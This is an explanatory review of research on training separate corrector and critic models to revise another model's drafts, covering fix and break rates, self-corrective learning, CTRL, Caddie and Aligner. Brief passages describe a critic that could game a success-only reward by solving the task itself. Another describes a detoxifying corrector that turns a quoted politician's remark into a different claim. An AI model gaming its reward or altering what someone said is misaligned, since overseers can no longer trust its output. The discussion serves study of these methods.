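# Training a Separate Corrector Model to Revise Another Model's Answers, and the Problem of Mismatched Drafts

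## What a generator and a corrector do, and how revision is scored

A language model normally answers a prompt in one pass, producing text from left to right. One way to improve the answer is to treat it as a draft and give it, along with the prompt, to a second model trained to write a better version. The first model is called the generator and the second the corrector, though some papers call the corrector a refiner, a fixer or an aligner.

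*Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A math problem asks how many hours Jennifer spends grooming her two dachshunds in 30 days if she grooms both every day and each takes 20 minutes. The generator wrote a short program that multiplied 20 by 2 and then by 30, and printed 1,200, the correct number of minutes. The corrector kept those lines and added the missing conversion to hours, a division by 60, so the program printed 20.

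### The two-step model

Welleck and colleagues write this arrangement as a product of two probabilities, summed over every draft y₀ the generator might produce:

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · pθ(y | y₀, x)

The prompt is x and the final answer is y. p₀(y₀ | x) is the probability that the generator writes the draft y₀ given the prompt, and pθ(y | y₀, x) is the probability that the corrector writes y given the prompt and that draft. θ stands for the corrector's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The product of the two probabilities is the chance that the generator writes y₀ and the corrector then writes y, and the sum adds these products over all possible drafts. For example, the answer "20 hours" can come from a draft that omits the conversion, which the corrector fixes, or from a correct draft that the corrector leaves unchanged.

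Nobody can list every possible draft, so in practice the system samples one draft and then one revision of it. It can also revise the revision. With two rounds the model becomes

p(y₂ | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · pθ(y₁ | y₀, x) · pθ(y₂ | y₁, x)

where the sum now runs over both the draft y₀ and the first revision y₁, and each further round adds one more factor. The corrector may also receive feedback on the draft, such as an error message from a compiler, as a third input.

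Because the generator and corrector have separate weights, an engineer can train the corrector while the generator stays frozen, with its weights unchanged. But the corrector's usefulness still depends on the drafts it receives. For example, a corrector that is good at adding missing unit conversions doesn't help a generator that never omits them.

### How a model learns to revise

The basic training example is a revision pair, which consists of a prompt, a worse answer to it and a better one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the corrector to imitate the better answer by raising the probability of that answer given the prompt and the worse answer.

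Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers. The model samples an answer, a checker compares it with the answer key and returns a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics the reward is often just 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward of 0 doesn't show the model how to fix its mistake, so the model has to produce a right answer by chance before RL can reinforce it.

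Training data are on-policy when they come from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from an older version or another source. Both drafts and revisions can be either. A model trained to revise drafts from an earlier version of itself may be learning to correct mistakes it no longer makes. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the drafts in training and the drafts in use.

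RL can also pull a model a long way from its starting point, so most methods add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, build on an objective of this shape:

average of [ reward − β · KL(model, reference model) ]

The KL term is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every output, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. β sets the weight of this term, so a high β keeps the model close to the reference.

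### Fixes, breaks and the net gain

First-attempt accuracy, a, is the share of problems on which the draft is right, and second-attempt accuracy is the share on which the revision is right. The net gain is the second minus the first, and it combines two opposite effects. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right, and the break rate, b, is the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong.

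A right final answer can arise in two ways. Either the draft was right and survived, which happens on a(1 − b) of the problems, or it was wrong and the corrector repaired it, which happens on (1 − a)f. Add the two and subtract the starting accuracy:

net gain = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f − a = (1 − a)f − ab

This is the same two-step sum, with all the drafts sorted into two groups. Reitich (2026) derives the same identity from raw counts in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that it is pure accounting. It holds exactly on any set of problems scored before and after revision.

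Suppose a generator gets 700 of 1,000 problems right, and revision has a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 4%. Revision fixes 90 of the 300 wrong drafts and breaks 28 of the 700 right ones, for a net gain of 62 problems, or 6.2 percentage points. With a stronger generator that gets 950 right and the same fix and break rates, revision fixes 15 drafts and breaks 38, so accuracy falls by 2.3 points.

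Revision raises accuracy only if the fix rate f exceeds the break rate b multiplied by a/(1 − a). Reitich notes that this multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so the stronger generator in the example would need a fix rate above 76% to offset a break rate of 4%. *HalluPrism* (2026) uses the same algebra to show that once accuracy passes 50%, lowering the break rate by one point helps more than raising the fix rate by one point.

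The formula also implies that, if both rates stayed constant from round to round, repeated revision would bring accuracy to f/(f + b). *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) proves this result for repeated repairs. In the example, the weaker generator's accuracy would rise to about 88%, and the stronger one's would fall to the same level. Real rates probably change between rounds, since the easy errors tend to be fixed first.

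In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, revise its own answers to the 1,319 grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test set. It fixed 381 of 1,089 wrong answers and broke 44 of 230 right ones. Accuracy rose by 25.5 points even though revision broke 19% of the right answers. That loss was small compared with the gain only because so few answers had been right to begin with.

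Figures for fixes and breaks aren't always comparable across papers, because some papers report them as shares of all problems. Kumar and colleagues report that their untrained base model fixed 4.6% of problems on the MATH benchmark and broke 15.8%, lowering accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Dividing the fixes by the wrong drafts and the breaks by the right drafts gives a fix rate of about 10% and a break rate of 30%. The two measures can differ much more than this. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report that DeepSeek V3.1 broke 8.5% of problems when it revised its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test. Only 13.5% of its first answers were right, so the break rate was 63%, although accuracy still rose to 20%.

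A scoring program has to find the final answer in free text, and it sometimes fails because the model reached its length limit or left a placeholder unfilled. If the revision states its answer more clearly, the score goes up even though the reasoning has not improved. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these format effects from changes in content and warns that one can be mistaken for the other.

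### Oracle, outside feedback, or neither

Papers on revision often mix three conditions that differ in what the reviser gets to know about the draft.

In the most generous condition, an oracle such as an answer key identifies the wrong drafts, and the system revises only those. The break rate is then zero by construction, and the gain, (1 − a)f, cannot be negative. Welleck and colleagues tested their corrector with and without an oracle on GSM8K, where the generator alone solved 8.57% of problems. Revising every draft raised this to 21.26%, and revising only the wrong ones raised it to 24.22%. By the net-gain formula, the three-point difference implies a break rate of about 35% when every draft is revised. Oracle results describe an upper limit, since a user who has the answer key has little need of a corrector. This objection does not apply when the oracle is used only during training. Kumar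 and colleagues, for example, reward answers against a key while the model learns but withhold the key at test time, as in real use.

In the next condition, the revising model receives outside feedback that falls short of the full verdict, such as software test results, a compiler message, pages from a search engine or another model's opinion. In their 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found wide agreement that revision works when such feedback is reliable. Unreliable feedback can make answers worse. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also received a helper text from a second model. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) gave models a rival answer and an argument for it. When Qwen3-8B, another small open model, had been right and the rival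 answer was wrong, it ended with the right answer only 53% of the time.

In the last condition, the reviser has only the prompt and the draft. A model that revises its own answer this way is doing intrinsic self-correction, a term from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). This condition is the hardest of the three and the closest to ordinary use, where nobody has checked the draft.

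### Why prompting alone disappointed

The simplest way to get a revision is to ask a model for one, with no extra training. Huang and colleagues repeated several early experiments that had reported gains from this method, with and without the answer key, and found that the gains disappeared without it. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but without it fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one round without the key cut accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

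Their main explanation was that the models could not tell right reasoning from wrong. Asking a model to look for problems made this worse, because it nudges the model towards another answer, and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are plausible enough for the model to choose one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later measured this effect. Averaged over three benchmarks, asking Llama3-8B the question again gave a fix rate of 29% and a break rate of 9%. A prompt that urged criticism raised the fix rate to 49% and the break rate to 32%, while a prompt that urged confidence lowered both.

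Some of the early gains had come from weak first prompts. One 2023 study of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own text, reported a rise from 44% to 67% on a task of writing sentences that contain given words. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without revision and 75.1% after it. Kamoi and colleagues found the same flaws across the literature. They concluded that no study had shown prompted self-correction to work on general tasks, except where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In their view, models could usually act on good feedback but struggled to produce it unaided.

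GPT-4's high initial accuracy also partly explains why its score fell after revision. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, it went from 191 right answers to 183. Reitich observes that it had only nine wrong answers to fix, so even fixing all of them would have raised the score very little.

How well this verdict holds for newer models depends on the model and the task. Stav and colleagues found that intrinsic revision helped more often than it hurt across five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The largest gains came on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. But Zhang tested 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found almost no gain on multiple-choice mathematics, though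 their main experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025.

The most recent evidence comes from *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), in which thirteen models chose between computer-system designs with the help of a deliberately flawed simulator, then reviewed their choices without being told whether they were right. GPT-6 Astra fixed 14 of 21 wrong choices and broke 1 of 153 right ones. GPT-5.6 Terra fixed 17 and broke 15, a net gain of only two. This test was easier than simply asking a model to check its answer, because the models could open additional files during the review and the prompt pointed them towards the simulator's limitations. Still, Astra's break rate of under 1% is far better than the 2023 results, and the blanket claim that language models cannot correct themselves by prompting is out of date.

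Many current models also revise their answers in the reasoning they write before responding. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on picture puzzles and found that, for every model, final answers were more accurate than the first candidates it considered. Such a model has already fixed some of the easier mistakes in its draft, so a corrector is left with fewer and probably harder ones.

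When a model is only prompted to revise, nobody has deliberately set its fix and break rates. Researchers have taken three positions on how to train for better rates. The first is to train a corrector for one particular generator, using that generator's mistakes. The second is to train one corrector on drafts from many generators, so that it can revise answers from any of them. The third is to use reinforcement learning to teach a single model to revise its own drafts, without a separate corrector.

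## The case for a separate corrector trained on the generator's own samples

The first position leaves the generator unchanged. Welleck and colleagues argued for it in 2022, when the strongest language models were too large for most researchers to retrain and companies offered some of them without releasing the weights. A person who wanted GPT-3 to use certain keywords or avoid offensive text could not change the model itself, but could collect its answers, score them and train a smaller model to improve them.

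Their second reason is that correcting may be easier than answering. A draft with the right strategy and one missing step already contains most of the solution, and a model that starts again loses that work. In one of their problems, Ralph watches television for 4 hours a day from Monday to Friday and 6 hours a day at the weekend, and the model has to find his weekly total. The generator multiplied both numbers by 7. The corrector changed the multipliers to 5 and 2 and kept everything else. The weak point in this argument is that the corrector must find the mistake before it can fix it, and the prompted models that Huang and colleagues studied mostly couldn't.

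Third, the corrector can have its own objective. The generator stays a general-purpose model, while the corrector learns to improve any quality that can be scored, such as correctness, keyword coverage or low toxicity. The scorer doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be an outside classifier or a program that runs code.

### Self-corrective learning

Nobody has a ready-made collection of corrections for one particular model's mistakes. Welleck and colleagues therefore build revision pairs from the generator's own samples, with an algorithm they named self-corrective learning:

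1. The generator writes several answers to each training prompt, and these go into a pool.
2. A value function v gives every answer a score. In mathematics the score is 1 if the program prints the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Any two answers to the same prompt form a pair if one scores higher. The lower-scoring answer y serves as the draft and the higher-scoring answer y′ as the target.
4. The algorithm draws pairs at random, with the probabilities below, and trains the corrector to produce the target from the prompt and the draft. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log pθ(y′ | y, x), which falls as the corrector gives the target a higher probability.
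5. The corrector revises answers from the pool. The value function scores these revisions, they join the pool, and the process returns to step 3.

The draw in step 4 favours targets that improve the draft a lot and targets that resemble it:

P(x, y, y′) ∝ exp( α · [v(y′) − v(y)] + β · s(y, y′) ) / Z(y)

Here s measures how similar the two answers are, and α and β weight improvement and similarity. Z(y) makes the probabilities of each draft's targets add up to one, so a draft with ten better answers doesn't count for more than a draft with two.

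Suppose the prompt asks for a sentence containing the words *rain*, *umbrella*, *street*, *run* and *bus*, and the value function is the share of those words that appear. The generator writes four answers:

- A: "People run in the rain." (0.4)
- B: "People run down the street in the rain." (0.6)
- C: "People run down the street in the rain to catch a bus." (0.8)
- D: "She opened her umbrella against the rain and had to run across the street for the bus." (1.0)

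These give six pairs: A can lead to B, C or D; B can lead to C or D; and C can lead only to D. Suppose A is the draft, its similarities to B, C and D are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, α is 10 and β is 5. The exponent for B is then 10 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.9 = 6.5.

| Target for draft A | Improvement | Similarity | Exponent | Probability | If β = 0 | If α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 18.6% | 1.6% | 71.5% |
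| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 50.6% | 11.7% | 26.3% |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 30.7% | 86.7% | 2.2% |

With both terms, the corrector most often learns to turn A into C, which keeps A's sentence and adds two of the missing words. Without the similarity term, it would mostly learn to replace A with D, an unrelated sentence. It would mostly learn to make the smallest change that gives any improvement if the improvement term were removed instead.

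For mathematics, every score is 0 or 1, so every pair has an improvement of exactly 1. The α term is therefore the same for all targets and cancels out, and similarity alone determines which correct program the corrector learns to produce from a given incorrect one.

The other, more serious consequence is that the corrector trains only on wrong drafts. A correct program already has the highest possible score, so it can never be the draft in a pair, and the corrector never sees an example in which the best revision is to change nothing.

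### Results on arithmetic

For the mathematics tests, Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, to solve word problems by writing short Python programs. The corrector started as a copy of this fine-tuned generator. They ran three tests of increasing difficulty: MultiArith, which contains simple arithmetic problems; a mixture of four such sets, which they called Multitask; and GSM8K. The corrector revised each draft once. The fix and break rates in the table follow from their accuracy figures by the net-gain formula.

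| Test | Generator alone | Every draft revised | Only wrong drafts revised | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.00% | 98.33% | 99.17% | 98% | 1% |
| Multitask | 49.02% | 73.53% | 78.24% | 57% | 10% |
| GSM8K | 8.57% | 21.26% | 24.22% | 17% | 35% |

On MultiArith the corrector fixed nearly every wrong draft and broke almost no correct ones. On GSM8K it fixed about one wrong draft in six and broke about one correct draft in three, probably in part because its training data lacked correct drafts. That lack matters less on easy problems, where a corrector that rewrites a correct program is likely to produce another correct one.

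Part of the gain also comes from having more weights. The generator and corrector together have about as many weights as GPT-Neo 2.7B, which scored 18.80% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning and 19.50% after other researchers also trained it on correct programs it had sampled itself. The corrector beats those two models by about two points, compared with nearly thirteen for its own generator. The corrector also sees the problem, so it could in principle ignore the draft and solve the problem from scratch. Welleck and colleagues didn't compare it with a copy of the same model trained on the same correct programs without drafts, which would have shown how much the drafts contribute.

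Besides testing the corrector on generators it hadn't trained with, Welleck and colleagues trained the same small corrector on samples from GPT-3 Instruct, a model roughly a hundred times its size. Training on GPT-3 Instruct's samples is closer to the case that motivated the method. GPT-3 Instruct solved 36.80% of GSM8K alone and 45.92% with the corrector.

That second figure comes from the oracle condition, and the paper gives no score for revising every draft. A break rate of 25% would have cancelled the gain. The corrector for GPT-Neo had a break rate of 35% on the same benchmark. If the GPT-3 corrector broke correct drafts at the same rate, it would have lowered GPT-3's accuracy in ordinary use, where nobody knows which drafts are wrong.

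### Results on keywords and toxic text

Keyword tasks avoid this difficulty because a simple program can check whether the required words are present, so the system can stop revising as soon as they are, without an answer key. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write sentences from lists of words (the CommonGen benchmark) and restaurant descriptions from lists of facts (E2E), and allowed up to three corrections. Coverage rose from 91.38% to 94.58% on CommonGen and from 91.50% to 98.77% on E2E, while fluency held steady or improved slightly.

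The main alternative is a decoding method that steers the generator towards the required words as it writes. NeuroLogic, one such method, reached 97.70% on CommonGen without a corrector, and adding the corrector raised this only to 97.80%. On E2E, the corrector alone beat both NeuroLogic (96.91%) and a slower, more elaborate version of it (96.97%).

The toxicity test is the strongest evidence for leaving the generator unchanged, because it directly compares a corrector with methods that retrain the generator. The generator was an unmodified GPT-2 Large, the corrector was a second GPT-2 Large, and the value function came from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. Each model continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times. The corrector reduced the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic from 52.0% to 2.6%. PPO and Quark, which retrain the generator with reinforcement learning,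 reduced it to 4.4% and 3.5% respectively. The corrector's text was also more fluent, with a perplexity of 11.81, compared with 14.27 for PPO and 12.47 for Quark (lower is better, and GPT-2 alone scored 11.31).

Perspective API supplied both the training signal and the final measurement, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier. The same may be true for PPO and Quark. None of these measures would detect the failure in one published example, where the prompt begins a sentence about what a politician named Waters said of the Trump administration. GPT-2 continued it with a string of insults, and the corrector replaced them with a remark about a trade agreement. The new sentence is polite and fluent, but it makes a different claim about what Waters said.

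### What pairing and exploration contribute

Welleck and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. Their baseline score of 78.24% on Multitask is the oracle figure, so these tests measure how well the corrector fixes wrong answers but not how often it breaks correct ones.

Removing the rule that the target must score higher than the draft cut the Multitask score from 78.24% to 62.35%. On CommonGen, the same change cut coverage from 94.55% to 91.76%, barely above the generator's own 91.38%. Drawing pairs uniformly instead of by the exponential formula lowered the score by only about one point on each task. Most of the benefit comes from teaching the corrector to turn worse answers into better ones, and the choice among better answers matters less.

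Without exploration, accuracy fell from 23.96% to 17.60% on GSM8K, from 78.24% to 73.49% on Multitask and from 99.17% to 89.20% on MultiArith, probably because the corrector had too few correct answers to use as targets. If every answer the generator sampled for a problem is wrong, the problem yields no training pairs. This must happen often with a generator that solves fewer than one problem in ten. Once the corrector finds one right answer to such a problem, every wrong draft for it in the pool becomes usable.

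Exploration also adds the corrector's failed revisions to the pool of drafts, where they can serve as the worse half of a later pair. This is useful when the system revises more than once, because from the second round on the corrector receives its own output.

The algorithm allows fresh sampling from the generator during exploration, but in the experiments the drafts for revision came from the existing pool. The generator's only drafts are therefore the ones it wrote at the start, and their share of the pool shrinks with every iteration. They don't go out of date, because the generator never changes. *BackPlay* (2026) makes the same argument for freezing the generator in diffusion language models, which write text by refining many positions over several steps. If the generator kept learning while the correction module trained on its errors, those errors would keep changing. With the generator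 frozen, the module trains on errors from the same model that people will use.

### Feedback in words

A score can show that a draft is bad but not what is wrong with it. Welleck and colleagues also tried giving the corrector a sentence of feedback with each draft, both in training and in use. For toxicity, the feedback named the kind of offence to reduce, such as profanity, and for keywords, it listed the missing words. The chance of a toxic continuation fell further, from 2.6% to 2.0%, and CommonGen coverage rose from 94.58% to 95.88%.

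Feedback helped more in arithmetic, raising accuracy on Multitask from 74.31% to 81.76% when the system revised every draft up to five times. But GPT-3 was given the correct solution when it wrote the feedback, and Welleck and colleagues presented the result only as a test of feasibility. When a program was correct, the feedback was only a statement that it was correct, which is information the corrector normally lacks. This seems to account for much of the improvement, because when the system revised only wrong drafts, feedback raised accuracy only from 79.80% to 82.35%.

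In real use, the feedback has to come from a model without access to the correct answer, and that model needs its own training.

### Critics trained by reinforcement learning

Welleck and colleagues named reinforcement learning as another way to train the corrector when they presented the work. Most researchers who took this up changed the division of labour as well. They train a critic, which reads the draft and writes feedback, and leave the rewriting to the frozen generator. If Q is the critic, π the generator and c the critique, the probability of a final answer y given a prompt x and a draft y₀ becomes

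p(y | y₀, x) = Σ Q(c | x, y₀) · π(y | x, y₀, c)

summed over all possible critiques. This puts the generator's full ability to work on the revision, where a small corrector would have to write the new answer itself. In exchange, the generator has to be able to follow criticism.

The forerunner, *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), trained a critic with 770 million weights to advise GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. For one task, sorting words alphabetically, *RL4F* first trained the critic by imitation on 40,000 artificial examples. Most paired a correctly sorted list with a sentence confirming that it was correct. In the rest, a program had introduced an error into the list, such as a dropped word, and added a sentence describing the error. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of lists correctly on its own but only 38.9% with this critic's help, because the artificial errors didn't resemble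 the ones GPT-3 made.

Akyürek and colleagues then trained the critic further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to how close GPT-3's revised list came to the right order. Accuracy rose to 66.1%, which made up for the earlier drop but was only slightly above the 65.9% reached with a fixed instruction to improve the answer and no critic. The critic still fell well short of accurate criticism, which would have brought GPT-3 to 75.9%.

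Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed the approach into CTRL, a method for writing code, in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. The generator and critic both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights, and training changes only the critic. Each critique contains an analysis of the draft, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict of correct or incorrect. In use, revision stops when the verdict is "correct".

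Training has two stages. In the first, the generator writes a program, a sandbox runs it against the problem's tests, and the critic writes a critique using a hint based on the results. The hint is to give brief praise if the program passed, or to suggest starting again if it failed completely. If the program failed in part, the hint includes the error message and the failing test. Xie and colleagues then removed the hints and used SFT to train the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and the program alone.

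The second stage uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same input. For each problem and draft the critic writes a group of critiques. The generator revises the draft once with each of them, and the sandbox tests the revisions. A critique earns a reward R of 1 if the revised program passes and 0 if it doesn't, and its advantage is

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose one critique out of four leads to a passing program. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful critique gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the first more likely and the others less likely, with a KL penalty to keep the critic near its starting point. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the draft teaches the critic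 nothing.

Xie and colleagues chose GRPO because the reward is noisy. It depends on both the critique and how the generator uses it. PPO, the method in *RL4F*, relies on a second network to predict the reward, and Xie and colleagues found in their trials that those predictions were too unreliable for stable training.

Xie and colleagues trained the critic on 18,820 programming problems and tested it without giving it any test results. The table gives scores on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. Xie and colleagues reported fixes and breaks as shares of all problems, and the table shows them converted to fix and break rates.

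| Source of the critique | Accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88% | | |
| Untrained model | 8.36% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Critic after SFT | 8.36% | 3.8% | 38% |
| Critic after SFT and RL | 11.76% | 5.1% | 11% |
| The same critic, five rounds | 16.24% | 10.0% | 11% |

SFT made the critic better at telling right programs from wrong ones. Its critiques led the generator to fix more drafts, but also to break so many others that accuracy did not improve. Reinforcement learning (RL) then added 3.4 points, about two thirds of which came from breaking fewer programs. SFT had also included correct drafts, with praise as the target, but it trained the critic only to imitate good critiques. RL rewarded a critique of a working program only if the program still worked after the generator revised it.

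The trained critic also matched the 11.76% that the untrained model reached when it could read the test results before writing its critique, so training helped about as much as access to those results.

The gains were smaller where the generator was already good. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, accuracy rose from 77.83% to 78.84% after one round and was 78.68% after five. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, accuracy rose from 30.54% to 33.21%, and the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

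CTRL, which trained its critic only on results, also led to bigger rewrites than self-criticism did. The average similarity between draft and revision was 0.31, against 0.48 when the untrained model criticised itself. Welleck and colleagues, by contrast, had built a preference for small edits into their pairing formula. Competition problems may need bigger rewrites, since changing one line can't fix a program built on the wrong algorithm.

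None of this requires access to the generator's weights. The training loop sends the critic's text to the frozen model, scores its response and updates only the critic. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) applies the same idea to models available only through a company's API, using a small advisor that writes guidance for each prompt.

### Critics for essays and for agents

CTRL depends on software tests, and many tasks have nothing comparable. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained critics for creative writing and research reports, using a large model as the judge. A better revision is weak evidence of a good critique here, because a capable generator may improve its text without following the advice. They therefore give the judge the prompt, draft, critique and revision together, and it checks whether the critique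 identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

They also measured how much a second attempt helps without a relevant critique, a control that most papers on revision leave out. On WritingBench, a test of writing quality, drafts from the open model Qwen3-8B scored 72.33. A second attempt with no critique raised the score to 73.30, and critiques written for other drafts raised it to 72.88. When the trained critic's critiques were matched to the right drafts, the score rose to 75.11. About a third of the total gain would therefore have come from a second attempt alone, and the rest depended on what the critique said about that draft. Critiques from an untrained critic fifteen times larger raised the score to only 73.82.

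Kim and colleagues directly tested whether a critic helps more when it is trained for the particular generator it advises. They trained three critics from the same starting model, each for a different generator, and used each critic's advice to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. The score of Qwen3-8B's first drafts rose to 75.96 with the critic made for it, 75.08 with the one made for Qwen3-4B, and 74.62 with the one made for Llama-3.2-3B. The matched critic did best, but each figure comes from a single trained model, and its lead of less than a point over the second-best critic could partly be luck.

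In that experiment the generator was also being updated, so the critic's training could become out of date. When Kim and colleagues updated the critic and the generator in turn over three rounds, using the same total amount of data, the score reached 76.72.

The newest work extends critics to agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) introduced Caddie, a method in which the critic comments on work in progress instead of a finished draft, as earlier critics did. In training, a frozen agent starts a task and stops at a random step. The critic writes sixteen pieces of advice for that point, and the agent continues once with each. Each piece of advice is rewarded according to whether the agent then succeeds at the task. In use, the agent can call the critic at any point, up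 to three times per task.

Both the agent and the critic were versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the agent's success rate was 21.6% alone, 23.3% with an untrained copy of the critic and 46.9% with the trained critic. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the trained critic raised the success rate from 23.8% to 49.7%.

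If a critic is rewarded only for final success, its best strategy on a one-step task may be to solve the problem itself and tell the agent what to write. Polezhaev and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method only for tasks in which the agent still has to search or act after receiving advice. The same caution applies to critics in mathematics and code, because a high score alone doesn't show whether the critic is revising the generator's work or replacing it.

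Polezhaev and colleagues also tested the case where the generator can be retrained. They trained the agent on MuSiQue by reinforcement learning until it stopped improving at 49.7%, slightly above the untrained agent with a critic. They then froze the trained agent and trained a critic with it in the same way as before, which raised success to 63.6%. An engineer with full access to the generator would do well to train it first, but a separate critic can still improve the result.

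## The case for one corrector attached to many models

An engineer who trains a corrector on one generator's mistakes may have to train it again when a new generator replaces the old one. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a small corrector once, on drafts from several models, and then attaching it to any model, including those available only through an API.

Ji and colleagues' motive was safety. Ideas about what a model should and shouldn't write keep changing, and users find harmful answers that nobody anticipated in training. The usual remedies are SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's choices between answers and then trains the generator to score well on it. Both change the generator, which is slow and expensive when the generator is large. Ji and colleagues' correctors had between 2 and 13 billion weights,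 so an engineer could retrain one much faster. Like Welleck and colleagues, they argued that improving an answer is easier than writing one, and a single training run raised the ratings of most of the eleven generators they tried.

### Pairs made by revising the draft

Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 queries from public collections of instructions and conversations. Eight open models wrote the drafts: three sizes of Vicuna, two of Llama 2 Chat, Alpaca-7B, and two newer versions of Alpaca that the team trained. After filtering, 57,000 query-draft pairs remained.

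GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and paid annotators then revised the drafts under written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. GPT-4 revised about 43% of them, the annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. Drafts that already met the principles stayed unchanged, which probably accounts for part of the remainder. The final dataset contained 50,000 triples of query, draft and revision.

The two model editors had instructions to make as few changes as possible and add no new information. In the instructions' worked example, a user wants to embarrass someone in return for an insult. The draft advises the user to rise above the insult but also suggests petty acts of revenge, such as messing with the person's things. The edited version keeps the advice and removes those suggestions.

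Welleck and colleagues' self-corrective learning pairs two answers that the generator wrote separately, so the better one may share nothing with the worse. In Ji and colleagues' data, a reviser wrote the better answer by editing the draft, so the differences between the two are mostly corrections. The data also include good drafts with themselves as the target, which Welleck and colleagues' mathematics pairs could not include. But Ji and colleagues' method needs a reviser who can improve the drafts, while Welleck and colleagues needed only a way to score them.

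### The loss and what it guarantees

Let π stand for the generator's probabilities and μ for the corrector's. The query is x, the draft in the training triple is y₀ and the revised answer is y_c. The combined system's probability of producing y_c is the two-step sum over all drafts y, which is at least as large as any one of its terms:

π′(y_c | x) = Σ μ(y_c | y, x) · π(y | x) ≥ μ(y_c | y₀, x) · π(y₀ | x)

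Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ(y_c | y₀, x) − log π(y₀ | x)

The left side is the loss the combined system would have under ordinary SFT on the revised answer. The last term depends only on the frozen generator, so training only needs to minimise −log μ(y_c | y₀, x), averaged over the triples. Reducing this loss lowers an upper bound on the combined system's loss. In code, the method differs from ordinary SFT by one line, which adds the draft to the prompt.

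If the generator writes a certain draft with probability 0.001 and the corrector turns that draft into the revised answer with probability 0.5, the combined system produces the revised answer with probability at least 0.0005. Raising the corrector's probability to 0.8 raises this lower bound to 0.0008. Real answers run to hundreds of words, so any exact draft is far less likely and the bound is very loose. It is even looser for a generator that would almost never write the training draft, because π(y₀ | x) is then close to zero. The derivation therefore supports the choice of loss but doesn't show that the corrector will work with a new generator.

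### Learning to copy first

A corrector starts as an ordinary language model, such as Gemma-2B or a small Llama 2. Such a model tends to answer a query in its own way, which would replace a strong model's answer with a weak one's if the draft came from GPT-4. Ji and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up that trains the corrector to copy the draft, and then train it on the revised answers. They took the idea from residual networks in image recognition, whose layers learn a change to add to their input instead of a whole new output.

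Copying matters most when the drafts are good, because a strong generator makes few errors and unnecessary changes could introduce new ones. Copying also lets a small corrector output text that it couldn't have written itself.

Ji and colleagues tested the warm-up with 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data. It improved the final corrector on both of their safety test sets, and they reported the largest benefit with about 10,000 or more copy examples. They noted that finding the best amount is difficult and takes extra training runs. Too much copying is also a problem, because a corrector that repeats every draft doesn't fix any errors.

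### A dial for the strength of correction

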